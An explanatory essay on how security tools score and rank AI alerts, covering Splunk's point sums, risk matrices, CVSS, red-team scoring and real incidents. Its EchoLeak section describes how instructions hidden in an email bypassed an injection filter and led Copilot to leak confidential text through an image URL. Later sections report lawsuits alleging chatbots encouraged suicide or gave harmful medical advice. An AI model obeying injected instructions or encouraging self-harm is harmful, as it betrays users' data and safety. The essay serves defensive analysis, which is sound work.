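Insults and stolen invoices are harder to measure in a common unit. A shop might decide that an abusive reply costs it £20 in refunds and lost business, so a hundred such replies would equal the £2,000 risk above. That figure could help a manager decide which project to fund, but it measures the shop's loss rather than the harm to customers. A customer who never complains may have been hurt as badly as one who takes her business elsewhere.

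### Five low events and one high event

Most products have no unit for their points. They start with levels such as low, medium and high, and attach numbers afterwards. Splunk's search for Cisco AI Defense gives a low event 20 points and a high event 80. Five toxic replies rated low would therefore total 100, and an analyst who opens the largest total first would start with them rather than with one injection rated high. If Splunk had chosen 10 points for "low", the replies would total 50 and the analyst would start with the injection, even though the events and the order of the levels would be the same.

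This happens because the levels form an ordinal scale. Colorado State University's teaching slides on security metrics give low, middle and high income as an example. A person who knows only these labels cannot tell whether five low-income households together earn more than one high-income household, because that depends on the actual incomes.

Knowing the gaps between levels would still not be enough to compare totals. In the second labelling, low is 10 and high is 80. Adding 10 to every level keeps the gap at 70, but it raises the total for the five low events from 50 to 100 and the high event's score from 80 to 90, so the order reverses again. Comparing totals for different numbers of events requires a ratio scale, which has equal units and a true zero, as money and weight do. Taking the maximum avoids the problem because any relabelling that keeps the levels in order also keeps the same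 event ranked highest.

A vendor could reply that it chose 20 and 80 deliberately, because a high event is four times as serious as a low one. That would be a substantive claim, which customers could dispute by asking, for example, whether they would accept four racist replies to prevent one successful injection. Jiang and colleagues' survey suggests that such ratios are uncertain, since its two ways of asking about severity produced very different ratios.

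### Risk matrices

A risk matrix combines levels with a grid instead of a sum. One side gives the probability of an event, the other its impact, and each cell gives an overall level. SurePath AI uses such a grid, but its sides are interaction risk and data exposure.

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is Tony Cox's 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than a tenth. Julian Talbot (2018), who defends matrices, notes that Cox also found that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different size and can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

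A simple example shows the second error. Suppose a company calls a probability "low" below 10% and "medium" from 10% to 50%, and calls any loss above £100,000 "high". A 9% chance of losing £1 million is low probability and high impact, with an expected loss of £90,000. An 11% chance of losing £110,000 is medium probability and high impact, with an expected loss of £12,100. If the matrix rates the second risk higher, staff will prioritise it even though its expected loss is about a seventh of the first's.

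Errors become more common when severe events are rare and mild ones frequent. Take a simple grid that measures probability and impact from 0 to 1 and divides each at 0.5. A risk is high if both values are above the line, low if both are below it and medium otherwise. Suppose that in some company the two are always related in this way:

probability = 0.75 − impact

A risk with an impact of 0.1 has a probability of 0.65, so its expected loss is 0.065, and the grid rates it medium. A risk with an impact of 0.4 has a probability of 0.35, so its expected loss is 0.14, more than twice as much, yet the grid rates it low. Every risk on this line rated medium has a smaller expected loss than every risk rated low. The grid therefore puts all of these pairs in the wrong order, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

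That relationship is contrived, and real risks are more scattered. But Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, notes that mixtures of likely, minor risks and unlikely, serious ones are quite common. AI alerts probably form such a mixture, since chatbots are rude far more often than they give away a customer database. A company that puts both in one matrix is therefore using it for the kind of mixture on which it works worst.

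Talbot accepts Cox's points but still recommends matrices for workshops, where they present complicated risks concisely and help a group reach a result in time. He warns that people who are inexperienced or have an agenda can produce misleading ratings with them. His defence is fair when a matrix is an aid to discussion, because the people in the room can object if a cell looks wrong, but it is weaker when software uses a matrix to rate thousands of prompts a day with nobody watching.

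Scoring in general can also be defended by how well it predicts. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) is mostly critical of scoring, but accepts that simple models that add up scores can beat intuition, provided people check the predictions against outcomes. The arithmetic does not have to be perfect if the scores pass that test. A security team could test its scores by recording whether high totals were followed by more real incidents than low ones. A total that mixes insults with intrusions can't be tested this way until someone decides what it should predict.

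### The arithmetic of CVSS

Security specialists have argued over the same problem in CVSS, the standard score for software flaws, for years. In version 3, an analyst describes a flaw by choosing a word for each of eight properties, and the standard converts the words to numbers. A flaw that an attacker can exploit over the internet gets 0.85 for that property, for example, and one that requires physical access gets 0.2. Two formulas then combine the numbers:

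exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability))

If the damage stays within the vulnerable system, the base score is the sum of the impact and exploitability subscores, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

We can score the hidden line in the manager's mail on the leaked invoices alone. The stranger can send it over the internet (0.85), with no special preparation (0.77) and no account on the system (0.85). The loss of confidentiality is high (0.56), and the other two losses are zero. If the assistant reads new mail by itself, no user interaction is needed (0.85), so exploitability is 3.89, impact is 3.60 and the base score is 7.5 (high). If the manager's request for a summary counts as user interaction, the user interaction value falls to 0.62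 and the base score to 6.5 (medium).

A toxic reply exposes no data, corrupts nothing and leaves the service running. Without any of these three losses, its CVSS score is zero, however much it hurts the reader. That is reasonable for a standard that rates security flaws, but it means a vendor cannot use CVSS to work out how many toxic replies are as serious as one injection attack.

Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected to the formula. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) summarises their complaint that the standard turns analysts' ordinal ratings into quantities without justifying the numbers. Spring's group compared this to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". The conversion also fixes relationships between unrelated properties, such as how much loss of confidentiality offsets a given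 difficulty of attack.

Art Manion, a critic of CVSS, told TechTarget that a single equation cannot suit every organisation (*CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*). Someone who runs safety-critical equipment might accept stolen data if the machines keep working, but the equation's weights are fixed. Manion thought an even bigger problem might be that people treat the base score as a measure of risk and "stop thinking about it".

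Supporters of CVSS put more of the blame on its users. In the mailing-list thread *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019), Bruce, from Intel's product security team, replied that this was a basic failure of vulnerability management and not the score's fault. He has a point, since FIRST's guidance warns against the practice. Still, people will misuse a score that is easy to misuse, especially if it is supplied free with every flaw.

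Mell and colleagues tested whether the equation works despite its odd form. They took 66 combinations of properties, which together describe 90% of the flaws in the main US database, and asked 12 experts to compare them in pairs. A voting procedure combined the experts' answers into one ranking. The CVSS scores differed from the nearest scores consistent with that ranking by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most, and 65 of the 66 combinations were in the right severity band.

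This is good evidence that the formula reproduces what experts think. But the experts came from the group that maintains CVSS, so it doesn't show that the experts are right about the damage. The test also left more than 2,400 combinations unexamined. Mell and colleagues, including Spring, agree that this kind of arithmetic is invalid in most cases, but they consider the scores acceptable for ranking flaws. The experts' comparisons support only ranking, so they don't justify an organisation adding the scores of ten flaws to see which server is worst.

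Software updates often fix several flaws at once, and Spring, Hatleback and colleagues warn in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2019) that there may be no reliable function for deriving an update's priority from the priorities of those flaws. In the second version (2021), Spring, Householder and colleagues also object to turning scores back into decisions. CVSS 3 scores have a stated accuracy of plus or minus half a point. By their reckoning, a score of 8.9 is 60% "high" and 40% "critical", but an organisation whose rules for critical flaws start at 9.0 will treat it simply as high.

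Version 4 of CVSS, which FIRST released in 2023, dropped the formula. Its designers began with about 15 million combinations of ratings and grouped them into 270 sets. Experts compared the sets in pairs, and the designers ranked the sets from their answers with Elo, the method used for chess players. Five members of the group then marked where "medium", "high" and "critical" should begin, and the designers averaged their choices. They then spread the sets over the scores available in each band and added small adjustments, so that any change in a rating moves the score by at least 0.1.

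Every score now rests on a judgement that one kind of flaw is worse than another, which answers the complaint about multiplying words. But the scores still can't be added, so two flaws at 4.5 do not amount to one at 9.0. In Elo, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A large gap between two sets of flaws therefore means that experts agree about which is worse, and they might agree almost unanimously even when the difference in damage is small. The conversion to a scale of 0 to 10 then stretches or squeezes those gaps to fit the old bands.

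CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon group where Manion worked, is still not convinced that anyone needs the number. Its *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* provides tables that convert the same ratings to the same final level without calculating a score, and argues that numerical scores are still open to misuse. The tables are enough for an engineer who only needs to know whether a flaw is critical.

A company could use the same method on AI alerts by asking security analysts and trust-and-safety reviewers to compare them in pairs. The resulting ranking would reflect both groups' judgments, unlike the 20, 50 and 80 in Splunk's rule, but the company would still have no basis for adding the results together.

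### Comparing harms without a common unit

Insults and stolen invoices can still be compared, despite these differences. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes two ideas that are often confused: things are incommensurable if no common unit measures them, and incomparable if no comparison between them holds at all. Things can be incommensurable and still comparable. A chatbot urging a teenager to kill herself is worse than an injection that makes an assistant answer in rhyme, and we can see this without a unit of harm. Likewise, the theft of a hospital's patient records is worse than one swear word.

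Closer cases are harder, and Chang's work helps to explain why. Suppose a manager compares a reply that demeans a customer with a leak of another customer's address, and judges neither to be worse. The two may still not be equal. If they were, a slightly worse leak that also included the customer's phone number would have to be worse than the insult, yet the manager may be unwilling to say so. Chang calls such things "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. Some philosophers reply that the manager is only unsure, or that "worse" is too vague to settle the matter. Either way, a numerical scale cannot record the judgement, because any two numbers are either equal or in a definite order. If a toxic reply and an injection both score 50, they appear equally bad even if nobody believes that they are.

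*Commensuration as a Social Process*, a 1998 article by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, examines commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of one common quantity. This simplifies decisions and lets people act on matters they know little about, which helps an analyst with a long queue. It also discards information, and people tend to lose sight of the choices behind a number once they use it routinely. An analyst who sorts by score is applying someone's opinion about how insults compare with injection attacks, probably without knowing it.

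The objection to Splunk's 20 and 80 is that the published rule gives no reason for counting one injection as four toxic replies, not that the two can't be compared. A company can often make progress without finding the correct ratio. In the example of five low events and one high event, the order changes when a low event is worth 16 points, a fifth of 80. The team therefore only has to decide whether those five replies are worse than that injection. The exact ratio doesn't matter if everyone agrees. If they disagree, the question is one of values, and somebody with the authority to answer it should do so before the software settles it by default.

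## Does a combined score change what gets handled first?

The choice of score can change which alert an analyst opens first. At a hypothetical company, one analyst watches three AI applications, and Splunk's search for Cisco AI Defense assigns the points. In one day, the public chatbot produces six findings for toxic replies, at 20 points each. The email assistant reads a hidden instruction in a stranger's message, and the guardrail flags the injection but lets it through, which scores 80. The counselling bot encourages one user to hurt herself, and the guardrail flags that reply as harmful content, so it gets the search's default score of 20.

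| Application | Findings | Sum | Maximum | Average | Sum at a flat 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Six toxic replies | 120 | 20 | 20 | 300 |
| Email assistant | One allowed injection | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Counselling bot | One reply encouraging self-harm | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

If the analyst sorts by sum, she starts with the chatbot. If she sorts by maximum or average, she starts with the injection, and the chatbot and the counselling bot tie for last. None of these rules puts the counselling bot first, although its user may be in immediate danger and a trust-and-safety reviewer would probably open that case first.

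She may not see a ranked list. Splunk's 24-hour rule raises an alert only when a total exceeds 100, so she gets one alert, about the chatbot. The injection and the self-harm reply stay in the store, and she will find them only if she searches for them or something else triggers an alert.

The last column uses the fixed 50 points in Splunk's settings instead of the graded scores. The chatbot's lead grows, and it is still the only application that raises an alert. The maximum and the average are now 50 for all three applications, so she can't use either to decide where to start.

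### Volume and the low default

Because the scores are added together, six minor findings outrank one serious one. The total doesn't measure volume very well either, because Splunk merges insults from the same ten-minute window into one row. Sixty insults in one window score 20, while six spread over an afternoon score 120.

Splunk's *Helpful Searches*, a collection of add-ons for risk-based alerting, includes a search that counts any one detection at most three times toward a total. This cap cuts the chatbot's total from 120 to 60 and moves the email assistant to the top. But no total now exceeds 100, so the analyst gets no alerts. With the flat score of 50, the cap leaves the chatbot's total at 150, and the chatbot still triggers the only alert.

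An older manual page, Splunk's *Removing redundant alerts with the dedup command*, goes further by counting repeated events only once. A team lists its noisy rules, and the search keeps one record from those rules for each score. The printed example doesn't check whether the records concern the same application. The chatbot's six rows and the counselling bot's single row come from the same rule and all score 20, so the search would apparently keep only one of the seven and could discard the self-harm reply as a duplicate of an insult. Splunk offers the example only as an illustration, and a team could fix this by adding the application to the comparison.

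The counselling bot has a different problem, which is that its whole category is limited to low scores. No way of combining scores can recover a difference that is missing from them. If Splunk raised encouragement of self-harm to 100, the highest score in its search, ranking by the maximum would put the counselling bot first. Ranking by the sum would still put the chatbot first, by 120 to 100, and the counselling bot would still raise no alert, because the rule requires more than 100. The company would have to change both the score and how it uses it, for example by setting that finding to alert directly.

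### Averages and rare failures

In the table, the average works as well as the maximum only because the email assistant had a single finding. A few minor findings on the same day would lower its average without making the injection any less serious.

Scores for systems under test can hide failures in the same way, because most attacks fail. *redteam report*, a documentation page for a command-line tool that retrieves Prisma AIRS results, shows a sample report with a risk score of 2.76 out of 100 for an application and a summary rating it "low risk". Overall, 140 of 4,362 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Malware generation had the highest success rate of the nine categories listed, at 6.9% (5 of 72), and six attempts rated critical also succeeded.

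Malware makes up so little of the test that even if all 72 malware attempts had succeeded, the overall success rate would have risen only to 4.7%. Palo Alto Networks doesn't publish the exact formula for its risk score, so it's unknown how much the score of 2.76 would have changed. But because that score is so close to the success rate, it probably also gives little weight to rare failures.

The sample report prints the malware figure but leaves it out of the summary, so an executive who reads only the summary will miss it. The recommendations don't help much either. The first, limiting the application's access to systems and data, is good advice against injections but wouldn't stop the model from writing malware for a user who asks.

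*DREAM* (2025), a framework for testing AI agents with chains of attacks, averages the severity of the chains and converts the result to an overall defence score from 0 to 100. It also reports success rates by type of risk, which a developer would need in order to decide what to repair.

### A correct alert from an inflated total

Splunk's best example of a useful combined score is in its article on Cisco's network-security tools. Splunk staged an account takeover in a laboratory. Scripts tried wrong passwords for one user, sent 18 login requests to his phone until one was approved, connected to the company network as him and uploaded data to a file-sharing site. Five rules produced 12 findings, whose scores added up to 385, against a threshold of 100. Splunk acknowledges that the rule for repeated login requests inflated the total by firing eight times.

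The published points don't quite match that explanation. The five rules scored 50, 100, 80, 70 and 85, which already add up to 385 with each rule counted once. If the 100-point rule had fired eight times, the total would have been 1,085.

Splunk argues that the alert was right, and this holds whichever total is correct. Without the login-request rule, the other four rules still add up to 285, far above the threshold. The analyst gets the whole sequence in one case, when she might otherwise have had to piece together 12 separate alerts.

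An inflated total can distort a ranking even when it doesn't change whether an alert is sent. The analyst gets the alert whether the user scores 285 or 1,085. But if she has several such cases and opens the highest-scoring one first, the extra 800 points could put this one ahead of a worse attack that triggered each rule only once.

The example is also unusually well suited to adding points, because all 12 findings concerned one user and one attacker. Splunk staged the attack, so the exercise doesn't show how often innocent users reach similar totals.

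### How consistently people score

The worked example uses fixed inputs, but in practice people have to choose them. The best evidence on how consistently they do this comes from CVSS, the standard score for software flaws. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users, each of whom rated four flaws.

The scorers surveyed often disagreed on basic facts. One flaw let an attacker plant malicious code on a web page that would run when anyone visited. 58% said the attack needed action by a user, and the rest said it didn't. Under the official guidance it does, because the victim has to visit the page. By the same reasoning, the manager's request for a summary counts as user interaction, so the hidden line in her mail should get the lower of its two possible CVSS scores. Judging by the survey, many experienced scorers would disagree.

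Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity level. One participant in the main survey admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to force a low score. Even so, about 80% found CVSS useful. Wunder and colleagues chose flaws and questions that experts had called difficult, so agreement on ordinary flaws is probably better.

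Published scores for the same flaw can differ too. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) cites a flaw scored at 8.8 in the main US database and 5.5 in another. A company that fixes "high" flaws first would fix this one early or leave it for later, depending on which database it uses.

Agreement can be much better when raters answer specific questions about similar threats. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, eight people rated threats using the CVSS questions and ten additional factors for AI agents. They practised on two examples first, and the researchers calculated each severity level from their answers. Pairs of raters ended up at the same level 92% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, which would be high if most of the 25 threats were at one level.

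*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) found less agreement when two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level in 96.7%. Even a one-level difference can matter, because in Splunk's search the step from medium to high adds 30 points, more than a toxic finding does.

Language models could make scoring faster, but they have consistent weaknesses. Jafarikhah, Thompson and Deans (2025), in *From Description to Score*, had five families of models score more than 31,000 flaws. The models tended to get the same flaws wrong, so combining their answers helped only slightly. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) found that models' errors on bug reports tend to go in particular directions. Such errors accumulate when a product adds up many scores, whereas random errors would partly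 cancel out.

Consistent scores can also be too similar to show which attacks to handle first. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems*, applied CVSS and three other systems to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks and prompt injections, and found that the scores barely varied. They averaged ratings from three language models, and averaging would reduce the variation, so the result is only moderate evidence against the scoring systems.

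These findings apply only partly to AI alerts. Splunk's search gives the same event the same points every time, so it avoids the inconsistency of an analyst who changes her mind. The inconsistency arises earlier, when each vendor decides how many points an event gets. Those decisions are probably harder than CVSS ratings, because vendors have to compare insults with break-ins without shared definitions.

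### How well scores predict attacks

A team could tolerate inconsistent scores if high scores reliably identified real threats. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, using 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Thirteen were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

CVSS gave a score of 7 or more to 12 of the 13 exploited flaws, but also to more than half of all 600 flaws. A team working through the high scores would have checked over 300 flaws to find those 12, so fewer than 4% of its checks would have found an exploited one. Sorting more finely wouldn't have helped much, because a request for the top 20 would have returned 198 flaws, most of them tied. The chatbot and the counselling bot have the same problem in the worked day when the analyst sorts by maximum.

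The researchers also examined the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. Of 1,226 flaws on the government's list, only about 20% had reached an estimate of 50% before they were listed, and 22% had no estimate by then. The 50% threshold is rather strict, because attackers use only a small share of flaws. An estimate of 10% may be reasonable and still rank a flaw near the top.

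When Koscinski and colleagues compared the top 100 flaws under CVSS, EPSS and two other systems, only five flaws appeared on all four lists. They attribute this to the systems measuring different things, such as how dangerous a flaw is and how likely someone is to exploit it soon, and they advise against averaging the scores. The same advice seems sensible for AI alerts, where one score may measure harm and another the evidence of an attack.

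The accuracy figures don't apply to AI alerts, because CVSS rates flaws before anyone exploits them, whereas many AI alerts describe something that has already happened, such as an insult that a customer has read. A company can still use the method if it keeps separate records of customers hurt by replies and of data lost to attackers. If it recorded only break-ins, every toxic reply would look like a false alarm.

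### How much the weights matter

Rankings of AI models also provide evidence, since many combine several test results into one score. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a leaderboard that ranks more than 4,500 models on six tests. When the researchers weighted the tests at random, the leader changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

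Other rankings are steadier. In *StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents at running an online shop, the top four models and the last one kept their places under three sets of weights. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking tasks, GPT-5.4 stayed first under every weighting, even when the researchers tripled the weight of one category at a time. *Dual Exam* (2026) falls in between, since GPT 6 Astra led under both weightings but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash moved from sixth to second.

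Weights probably matter less when the same models do well at nearly everything, but AI applications differ more in the kinds of problems they have. In the example day, the chatbot has only toxic replies and the email assistant has only an injection, so their order depends only on the weights.

A ranking can also look stable overall while the order at the top changes considerably. *ABAQUS* (2026) ranks languages by the digital resources available for them. When it switched to equal weights, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.959 with the old one, where 1 means the same order, but only 0.220 within the top 20. A security team mostly acts on the top of its list, so a high overall correlation could be falsely reassuring.

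*BenchScope* found that the choice of tests affected the ranking more than the weights did. Removing one of the six tests dropped the leader to fourth. For AI alerts, this suggests checking what a product detects before debating how it assigns points. Splunk's lack of a test for harmful content lowered the self-harm reply's priority more than the choice between a sum and a maximum did.

### Red-team scores that weight severity

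Several recent projects try to improve on a plain count of successful attacks. *CART* (2026), a tool that attacks language models and ranks the failures it finds, rates each failure on severity, the number of people or systems affected ("blast radius"), how reliably it recurs, and the judge's confidence. It then uses a weighted average of the four ratings to assign a priority from P0, the most urgent, to P3.

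Suppose the counselling bot's reply rates 5 out of 5 for severity but 1 for blast radius and 1 for recurrence, because it reached one person and rarely happens. The chatbot's swearing rates 2, 4 and 5. The judge is certain about both, so each also gets a 5 for certainty. With equal weights, the counselling bot scores 3.0 and the chatbot 4.0, so an engineer would fix the swearing first. If severity gets 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, the counselling bot scores 4.2 and the chatbot 2.8, which reverses the order.

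*CART* leaves the weights to the user, but suggests weighting severity more heavily for consumer products and blast radius more heavily for business systems. This is sensible when scoring one product at a time, but if the company uses different weights for its counselling bot and its email assistant, it can no longer rank their scores on one list.

Some scores include factors that have little to do with urgency. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives severity a weight of 0.4, and breadth, novelty and reproducibility 0.2 each. Novelty is useful to researchers looking for unknown weaknesses, but for a team deciding what to fix, a familiar attack that works is as urgent as a new one.

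Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) provide the clearest comparison with a plain success rate in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*. They tested nine openly available models with 989 prompts about financial wrongdoing, including insider trading, account takeover and discriminatory lending. Three language models judged each reply and rated harmful ones as low, medium or high, scored as one third, two thirds and one. The score also included credit for safe alternatives, a slightly smaller penalty for replies with a legal or ethical disclaimer, and a small deduction when the judges disagreed.

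When each model received each prompt once, the severity-weighted score ranked the top four models and the last one in the same order as the success rate did. The main change was in the middle, where Qwen3-8B fell from fifth to eighth.

The top-ranked model changed once an attacker model could rephrase its requests over several rounds. By the fifth round, attacks had succeeded 80.1% of the time against Qwen3-30B-A3B and 95.9% of the time against Nemotron-3-Nano. A bank choosing by attack success rate would pick Qwen, but Nemotron had a slightly better weighted score, −0.266 against −0.271 on a scale from −0.6 to 0.5. That gap is too small to justify choosing a model that failed far more often, and it may partly come from the credit for safe alternatives or the penalty for disagreement.

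The study by Dimino and colleagues is fairly good evidence that severity weights can change a decision, but weaker evidence about mixed alerts. They put discrimination and account takeover on one scale but judged only what the models wrote. None of the models could search an inbox or send invoices, so the study doesn't compare a harmful reply with an actual theft.

### Tests of alert queues

No known study directly tests a queue that mixes content harms with security threats. The closest studies use ordinary security alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares five ways for a language model to investigate alerts, but each investigation starts from a single alert, so the model never has to choose which alert to open.

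*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) is a little more relevant, because its alerts come from an engine that combines several signals into one risk score. A language model receives the score, some background and the last 25 events, then labels the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review". None of these labels suits the counselling bot's reply. "Malicious" would be wrong because no attacker was involved, and "benign" would be much worse.

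Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply. They could give three groups of analysts the same day of alerts, sorted by sum for one group, by maximum for another and into separate lists for the third, and time how long each group took to reach the self-harm reply. Some analysts might find the reply quickly in any list, since Splunk's record names the guardrail that fired.

Until someone runs such a test, the claim that a combined score distorts priorities depends on how a company uses the score. An analyst who opens only cases that score above the threshold will work on the chatbot's insults while the counselling bot's user waits, unless someone else is reviewing replies flagged for self-harm.

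## Which events have done more harm in practice?

The counselling bot's reply ranked low partly because harmful content is scored below injection by default. Splunk's search does this before anyone has looked at either event, and AIShield's rules also rank toxicity below injection. This default would make sense if security threats usually did more harm than harmful content, but past incidents are only weak evidence that they do, partly because the records are poor.

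### What vendors accept and what reaches the news

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compared the problems AI vendors accept reports about with those that reach the public and those that academics study. They took 264 vendors from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner and looked for each one's disclosure policy, which tells outsiders which flaws to report and how. They found policies for 168, some little more than an email address. The other 96 (36%) had no channel for reports.

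Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned problems specific to AI. The figures on scope come from those vendors, and the table counts mentions across their policies.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
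| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The counts are weaker evidence than the percentages that vendors take injection much more seriously than harmful output. Policies accept each of them ten times, but refuse injection four times and harmful output twelve times. With only 14 mentions of injection, two vendors switching from acceptance to refusal would cut its acceptance rate from 71% to 57%. The output category also includes "insecure" output, so it isn't purely content harm.

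Vendors' reasons for excluding AI problems have little to do with how severe the harm is. Eight vendors wanted a demonstrable impact, seven said that the model was behaving as expected, and five wanted a failure they could reproduce. Four judged the risk low, and two said that they could not patch the problem. Google added that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". The vendors' own classification rules suggest that this is a fair reason not to pay a bounty, but a problem confined to one session can still cause severe harm, such as when a reply encourages the user to kill herself.

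Bounty prices also provide little evidence about harm. Of 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same price tiers as for ordinary software, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less.

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 vendors into three groups. They called 46 proactive because these vendors say how to report AI problems, and 115 silent because their policies don't mention AI. They called the remaining 103 restrictive because seven refuse AI reports and 96 have no reporting channel.

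For public incidents, the researchers used the AI Incident Database, which draws mostly on press reports and submissions by the public. They started with 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024 and kept the 320 that involved 47 of their vendors. Using the MIT repository's categories, they put 26% under discrimination and toxicity, 25% under system failures and limitations, 15% under misinformation, and 11% under compromised privacy.

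Piao and colleagues conclude that most public incidents concern content safety, but their figures support a weaker claim. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation add up to 41%, which is the largest group but less than half. Elsewhere they give 47% for toxic content and false information alone, which is hard to reconcile with the 41% because that total should already include both.

The share of attacks is even less clear. The paper gives 29% for security attacks and "lack of capability or robustness" combined, but the second category includes systems that fail without an attacker. That category is also part of the 25% for system failures, so attacks could make up as little as 4% of the incidents. On any of these readings, content incidents outnumber attacks.

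In academic research, by contrast, over half of 260 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024 dealt with attacks on models, such as copying them or corrupting their training data. This is unsurprising because security conferences publish security research, and the researchers list their choice of conferences as a limitation.

Vendors also moved later than either group. The years 2023 and 2024 account for 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers, but 70% of the mentions of AI in disclosure policies. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track problems such as toxic replies, which only 5% of vendors currently accept as reportable. They don't argue that vendors should start paying for these reports.

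### Deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

The most serious content cases have gone to court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion chatbot Character.AI, alleging that the app caused the death of her 14-year-old son. Moen (2026) describes what followed in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court dockets published by an app maker. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia's side permanently dismissed the case that October. Three other families' suits against the company ended the same way.

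As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. A settlement is not a finding of fault, and the judge in Garcia's case never decided whether the app caused the death. The company's bankruptcy filing that month does not show how much the suits cost it, since *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports serious revenue problems.

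Newer cases mostly concern OpenAI. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company that same week. Florida had sued in June. By late October, no court had ruled on any of the states' suits.

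Two of the injury claims would be hard for a toxicity filter to catch because neither depends on the chatbot having been rude. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT drew him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, made him put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If the pastor's account is right, a guardrail that looks for abuse would have scored the advice at zero.

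An incident with the chatbot of DPD, a parcel company, is at the other end of the same category. In January 2024 a British customer who couldn't find his parcel got the chatbot to swear and write a poem about how useless it was. DPD switched off the AI part of the service. The customer's screenshots spread widely online and embarrassed the company, but nobody was hurt.

### EchoLeak and the Binance theft

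EchoLeak, the best-known injection case of 2025, closely resembles the hidden line in the manager's mail. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could email the user instructions worded as if for a human reader, which helped the email get past Microsoft's injection filter. When the user later asked a related question, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions, putting confidential text in the web address of an image. The user's browser would fetch the image automatically, which sent the text to the attacker.

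Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10. It scored the flaw as needing no user interaction, so it presumably would not count a manager's request for a summary of her mail as interaction. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak therefore shows that the attack works but does not add to the known harm.

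Attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026, but the theft's connection to prompt injection is uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the exchange's incident report. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they offered another engineer a fake job and got him to run a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script and took the money. By 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted around $2.85 billion of it, and Binance had promised to cover customers' losses.

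Constantin doesn't describe what the attackers did with the AI tool and doesn't call it prompt injection. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says every other step was conventional, including the fake recruiter, the reused passwords and a permission that was too broad. How much of the $6.3 billion should be attributed to AI depends on whether the attackers could have reached those two developers some other way. As in the chatbot suits, the loss is certain, but how much the AI contributed is in doubt.

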